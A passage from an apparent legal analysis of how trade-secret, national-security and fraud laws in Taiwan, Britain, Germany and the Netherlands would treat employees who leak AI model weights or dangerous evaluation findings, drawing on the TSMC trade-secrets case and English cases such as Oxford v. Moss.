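The thieves in this case had no apparent connection with a foreign government. ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* reports that the court found Chen had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", and a private company from a friendly country stood to gain. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the two-nanometre technology reached third parties. Linwei Ding also seems to have acted mainly for his own career, but an American judge acquitted him of espionage and sentenced him to just under a year.

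AI models do not appear to be on Taiwan's list. The list began in December 2023 with 22 technologies, in fields such as defence, cybersecurity and semiconductors. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the government planned to add ten more, including AI chip design. By November 2026 the list had 42 items, and Digitimes (2026) reported a proposal to expand it to 46. The proposal covers AI, among other fields, according to SETN's *黃仁勳情迷女間諜？* (2026), and the government expects to finish its review by the end of the year. The government does not seem to have announced an entry for trained models or their weights.

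If Taiwan added weights to its list of protected technologies, an engineer who took them to a start-up in Japan or California could face the same charge as Chen. For now, the ordinary Trade Secrets Act applies, with a maximum sentence of five years, or ten if the thief intends to use the secret abroad. Adding capability findings to the list would achieve less, because the National Security Act protects only listed technologies that are also trade secrets, and Taiwanese law, like American law, requires a trade secret to have economic value.

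### Leakers with no foreign buyer

The ideological leaker may be easier to convict under these countries' ordinary criminal law than under their national security laws. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act, like Germany's, applies to someone who intends either harm to the secret's owner or an unlawful benefit. English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret, and in *Oxford v. Moss* (1979) a court held that a student who borrowed an exam paper to read the questions had not stolen the information in it. But the Fraud Act 2006 punishes people who dishonestly abuse a position in which they should protect someone else's financial interests, if they intend to make a gain or cause a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years. The government's notes on the Act give the example of an employee who clones a software company's products to sell them. The departing engineer did much the same, and an employee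 who gives the weights away may intend to cause the developer a loss.

The leak is harder to punish if the evaluator's employee posts a pathogen procedure publicly. Britain's section 1 and the Dutch espionage law could cover the procedure whatever its economic value, but only if the employee acts for a foreign state or intends to benefit one. German and Taiwanese trade secret law can apply without a foreign connection, but only if the procedure has economic value. The British Fraud Act does not require a trade secret, though the prosecutor would have to prove that the employee intended someone to gain or lose money, when the real harm is to public safety.

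English civil law protects the developer better. A developer suing for breach of confidence must show that the information was confidential and that the employee had a duty to keep it so, but does not have to show that it had commercial value. A judge could therefore forbid the employee to publish the procedure, if the developer found out in time to seek an injunction.
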